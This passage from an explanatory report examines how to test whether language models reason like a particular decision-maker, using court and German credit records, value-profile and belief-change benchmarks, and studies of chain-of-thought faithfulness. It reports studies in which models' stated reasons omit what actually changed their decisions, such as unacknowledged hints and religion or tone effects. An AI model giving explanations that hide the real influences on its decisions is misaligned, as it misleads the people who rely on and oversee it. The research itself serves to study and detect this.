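| GPT-5.4 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Minimax M2.7 | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.06 | 0.63 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | −0.21 | 0.70 |

The estimate rose for eight of the ten models, but the gain was statistically significant only for the last three in the table. Showing a model how its weights differed from the court's was riskier. Claude Haiku 4.5 rose to 0.70, but Grok 4.1 Fast fell from 0.84 to about 0.50.

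Across all models and prompt types, the similarity between a model's weights and the court's correlated 0.85 with the model's accuracy. For this court, accuracy was a reasonable guide to how closely a model's reasoning matched the court's. Some of that correlation is built in, because the court's weights come from the same decisions used to score accuracy, so a model that weighed most features in the opposite direction was unlikely to score well.

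The court's weights also capture only part of its reasoning. A regression using them ranked a violation above a non-violation 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A model could match the weights closely and still miss whatever decided the harder cases.

### Comparing models with a bank

The second record was the German Credit dataset, which describes 1,000 loans using 20 cues, including loan size, credit history and employment status. Weller and Barkett tested five models on 600 of the cases, half good risks and half bad.

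Similarity ranged from −0.25 to 0.06. Accuracy was between 44% and 54%, compared with 71.5% for a regression fitted to the record. The cues predicted each model's own decisions very well, so the models were applying fairly consistent policies rather than guessing. Those policies differed from the one in the record and from each other. DeepSeek-v3.2 rated 5.5% of applicants as good risks and GPT-5.4-mini rated 68% as good, yet their accuracy was similar, at 52.5% and 48.3%.

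Telling the models the record's weights raised every similarity score, but none went above 0.21. When Weller and Barkett told Grok 4.1 Fast that it approved too few people, it approved 99.5% of them. Similarity and accuracy correlated at 0.77, but the correlation fell to 0.36 without GPT-5.4-nano.

Weller and Barkett suggest that the court applies a public and stable standard, which models could learn from their training text, while the bank's policy mixed sensible criteria with the social judgments of its time. Errors in the bank data are a simpler explanation for some of the difference. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* page, which provides a corrected version, says the widely used older release has severe errors in its coding information. A regression doesn't use the category names, but a language model reads them and would reason from the wrong facts.

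It is also unclear whether the good and bad credit labels record the bank's judgments or how the loans turned out. Weller and Barkett treat them as the bank's own ratings, but the documentation for *South German Credit Data* calls them a "credit risk outcome". If they record outcomes, the fitted weights describe what predicted a good loan (the environment side of the lens model) rather than what influenced the bank's staff. The credit results are therefore much weaker evidence about institutional reasoning than the court results.

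### What a similarity score leaves out

Both targets in this study were institutions. A court's record combines the decisions of many judges, so its average weights may not describe any one judge. The record is also much longer than most personal records. By Dawes's rule of 15 to 20 cases per cue, 45 cues require 675 to 900 decisions. The court's 1,000 decisions would be enough, but the officer's 200 would not.

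When the record is short, the similarity score needs its own ceiling, which the foundation could estimate by calculating the officer's weights separately from two halves of her decisions and comparing them. If her two sets of weights had a similarity of only 0.8, a model that scored 0.75 would be about as close to her as the data could show. Cao and colleagues found that the weights of the models they studied were very stable between halves, with reliabilities of 0.91 to 0.99, but they had tens of thousands of comparisons for each model.

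Cosine similarity also ignores how generous a decision-maker is. A model could have exactly the officer's weights and still reject nearly everyone because its cut-off was too high. Small weights also barely affect the similarity, even when they matter a great deal. Suppose the officer's weights were 0.8 on need, 0.6 on track record and 0.1 on whether the applicant's director went to her old university. A model with the same first two weights that ignored the university would have a similarity of 0.995. The similarity would be the same if the model gave the university a weight of 0.1 and the officer ignored it.

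Finally, like any captured policy, the score misses cues that nobody coded and rules that a simple sum can't express.

### Asking how much each reason matters

A more direct method is to have people rate their reasons and test whether a model gives the same ratings. This can cover reasons that seldom vary in the record. But the ratings are self-reports, and people may be mistaken about what influences them. Giving credit for near misses can also make a model that always picks the middle rating look accurate.

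Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, compare priorities instead of single ratings. A questionnaire measures how important 19 values are to a person, and a language model labels which of them appear in a reply to a request for advice. The researchers then compare the two orderings, including how many of the person's top values are also prominent in the reply. They say they are not trying to predict what people would choose. A reply could therefore score well by discussing tradition and security at length and still recommend something the person would never do.

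### Predicting how one person's view will change

Another test is to introduce a new fact and see whether the model can predict the person's response. For example, would the officer still give credit for the clear prose if she learned that the applicant had paid a professional bid writer? A model that had only learned to copy her past decisions would have little basis for an answer.

In *HugAgent*, Li, Mo and colleagues (2025) tested this with individuals. They recruited more than 120 people and kept 54 after quality checks. A chatbot interviewed each person about their reasons for supporting or opposing universal healthcare, surveillance cameras and changes to zoning (the rules about what people may build where). In a separate questionnaire, participants rated their support from 1 to 10 and the importance of various reasons from 1 to 5. They then rated both again after imagining a new fact,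 for example that the authorities would keep camera footage for only two days.

This produced 1,742 test items. In 356 of them, the model had to infer a belief from the interview, such as whether the person thought more accurate technology would increase support for cameras. In the other 1,386, it had to predict the person's ratings after being given a new fact. A prediction counted as correct if it was within one point on the 5-point scale or two on the 10-point scale.

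| Prediction | Inferring a belief | Predicting ratings after a new fact |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with another person's interview on the same topic | 54.5% | 39.3% |
| GPT-4o with demographics only | 58.5% | 39.8% |
| GPT-4o with the person's interview on another topic | 58.6% | 44.6% |
| Most common answer for everyone | 65.8% | 58.2% |
| GPT-4o with the person's interview on the same topic | 74.7% | 63.1% |
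| Best result from any system | 77.6% | 68.6% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 84.8% | 85.7% |

The best system closed 62% of the gap between guessing the most common answer and the retest ceiling when inferring beliefs, but only 38% when predicting ratings after a new fact. These percentages are rough because the ceilings are based on only 13 people. Eighteen returned for the retest, but Li and colleagues excluded five for inconsistent demographic answers. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

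GPT-4o used information about the individual, since another person's interview did not help. But an interview with the same person about a different topic barely helped. Compared with demographics, it was no better for inferring beliefs and about five points better for predicting changes. Li and colleagues conclude that the models were matching associations within a topic and had not learned how the person reasons.

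That is plausible, but another possible explanation is that someone's reasons for opposing surveillance cameras reveal little about their views on housing. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers would need to find out how well anyone could make the prediction, perhaps by asking the person's friends to try. Digital twins in other studies also improved most when given records related to the questions.

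The models failed most clearly at predicting whether a person's view would change. On healthcare, GPT-4o predicted this correctly 49% of the time and Qwen2.5-32B 33% of the time, while random guessing would be right 50% of the time. People's own retest answers agreed 80% of the time, though with so few people the true figure could be from 62% to 98%. When a view did change, GPT-4o predicted the direction correctly 89% of the time. The models usually erred by predicting that people would keep their existing view.

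An overall score can hide this. On Li and colleagues' combined measure of direction, GPT-4o scored 82% and people scored 89%. The published figures imply that getting the direction right accounts for 70% of this measure, and noticing whether there was a change accounts for 30%.

Longer interviews didn't help with changes. Accuracy stayed within about one point as the model received more interview answers. In tests on the surveillance topic, most of the useful information was in the first seven answers, and replacing the later questions with ones about the weather didn't lower accuracy.

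This kind of test comes closest to what the foundation wants to know, since it covers situations outside the record. Its weakness is that participants only imagined the new facts and reported what they would think. The officer might say a paid bid writer would make no difference to her, then mark down the next application written by one.

### Why a model's written reasoning is weak evidence

Reading the model's reasons may seem easier. Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and any model can explain a decision afterwards. If the explanation cites need and clarity, as the officer would, the foundation might conclude that the model thinks as she does.

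That would follow only if the explanation were faithful, meaning that it reflected what influenced the decision. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) defines faithfulness in a way researchers can test. They add something to the input and record whether the decision changes and whether the explanation mentions the addition. A faithful explanation mentions the addition if and only if it changed the decision. The correlation between changed decisions and mentions across many cases measures how faithful the explanations are.

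Suppose the foundation rewrites 100 applications in clumsier prose, and the model changes its decision on 20 of them. If its explanations mention the writing in 15 of those 20 cases and in 60 of the other 80, the rate is 75% in both groups. The correlation between mentioning the writing and changing the decision is then zero, so the mentions are not evidence that the writing affected a decision, even though their frequency makes the model seem open about that influence. If the explanations mentioned the writing in only 8 of the other 80 cases, the correlation would be 0.62.

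Models often fail this kind of test. In one common version, researchers add a suggested answer to a question. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the suggestion only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Both models date from early 2025. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), models trained to reason at length are more faithful than others but far from perfect.

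A planted hint is artificial, so Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, looked for influences on ordinary decisions. They had seven models screen job candidates, loan applications and university applicants. For each task, a language model suggested features that might matter, then wrote two versions of each application that differed in one feature. The researchers kept the features that significantly changed a model's decisions but were cited in its reasoning in at most 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

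In the loan task, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants 3.7 percentage points more often when a sentence linked them to a minority religion. When that sentence changed the decision, the model cited religion in its reasoning only 12% of the time. In one pair of applications, it called the same level of debt insurmountable in one version and outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the other.

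Two of the models resembled the grants officer. Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 3 27B approved loan applications 3 to 4 percentage points more often when the tone was formal, and seldom gave tone as a reason. These effects are small, and each concerns one feature of an application. The method can't find an influence that nobody thinks to suggest, but it shows that a model, like a person, can favor well-written applications while explaining its decisions in terms of finances.

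Examining a model's internal activity is not yet a reliable alternative. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, found that some language models' internal activity distinguished human writing from AI writing well, but their answers did not. So evidence that a model internally represents how clear an application is would not show that it used clarity to decide.

### Grading the reasons

Developers sometimes have another language model (a "judge") grade how closely a model's written reasons resemble a person's. Judges seem to read the reasons well enough, since the one Arcuschin and colleagues used agreed with people 84% of the time about whether a model had cited a particular feature. But two judges can agree about every quality of two texts and still disagree about which text is better. In Cao and colleagues' study, this happened in 14.5% of the cases where a pair of judges had no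 recorded disagreement about the separate qualities. A score for "reasons like the officer" may therefore depend on which judge the foundation uses.

A bigger problem is that the judge compares two pieces of writing, and neither has to reflect what led to the decision. Rewarding the resemblance could make this problem worse. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models explained their decisions by editing the input in a way that should change the answer. Prompting them with rationales made the edits look more like the evidence people pointed to, but also made them less likely to change the model's own decision. Larger models did better on both measures, so improving one doesn't always worsen the other.

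*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that asking a model for reasons may also change its decision. If the foundation tests a model that gives reasons and then uses one that doesn't, it may have tested a different decision policy from the one it uses.

Explanations are more useful if the foundation treats them as predictions. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) judge an explanation by whether it helps someone predict what the model will do when the input changes. In one example, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the range of numbers a short program could produce in 26 of 30 attempts. The proposed explanation was that the variable names "max" and "min" had misled it. When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the error in only 1 of 30 attempts.

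An AI agent ran these investigations, testing 5 to 15 edits in each, for about $1 to $2 per investigation. The foundation could afford to do the same for many of the model's decisions. If the model's stated reason for rejecting an application is a weak budget, the foundation can strengthen the budget and see whether the decision changes. It could then show the officer the same two versions. If the edit changes her decision too, that is evidence that she and the model reason alike, and it doesn't depend on what either of them wrote. She can't judge as many versions as the model can, so the foundation should save her time for the edits on which competing models disagree.

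### When a closer match is not wanted

Even with a perfect measure, the foundation would still have to decide whether it wants a match. A model with a similarity of 1 would have copied the substantial weight that the credit record gave to two attributes that anti-discrimination law may protect. On Weller and Barkett's measure, the borrower's sex and marital status (a single variable in the data) had a relative weight of 0.16 and being a foreign worker had a weight of 0.13, compared with 0.17 for employment history.

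The language models' average weights on the two protected attributes were 0.08 and 0.11, lower than the record's. When Weller and Barkett told the models the record's weights, the models adopted only some of them. The average weight on the borrower's checking account rose from 0.18 to 0.35, and that on the length of the loan rose from 0.06 to 0.18. But the weight on sex and marital status barely changed, and the weight on being a foreign worker fell in four of the five models.

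The models may have departed from the record because of safety training, in which case they were right to do so. Weller and Barkett can't rule out that the models were poor at adopting an unfamiliar policy. In either case, the models' statements would have been a bad guide to their decisions. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled foreign-worker status highly important in 57% of cases, although its decisions gave that status little weight once it had the record's weights.

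*Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) notes that the older release of the dataset reverses the foreign-worker labels, so that fewer than 5% of the borrowers appear to be German. Correcting the labels would not change the size of the weight in this example, but it would change which group the record seems to favour, so anyone using a record to look for discrimination has to check first what its columns mean.

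The grants officer might similarly give lower scores to charities run by recent immigrants, partly because their applications are in less polished English. Deleting the directors' nationalities from the files would not solve this, because a model could still learn much of the same pattern from her preference for clear writing. The foundation would need to test the model on pairs of applications that differ only in the directors' nationality, and on others that differ only in the quality of the English. It could then report how closely the model matches her on need and track record separately from how much weight the model gives nationality. The foundation wants a close match on need and track record, but zero weight on nationality, whatever weight she gives it. Clarity is harder to settle, because she might endorse her preference for it, and the foundation would have to decide whether it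 agreed.
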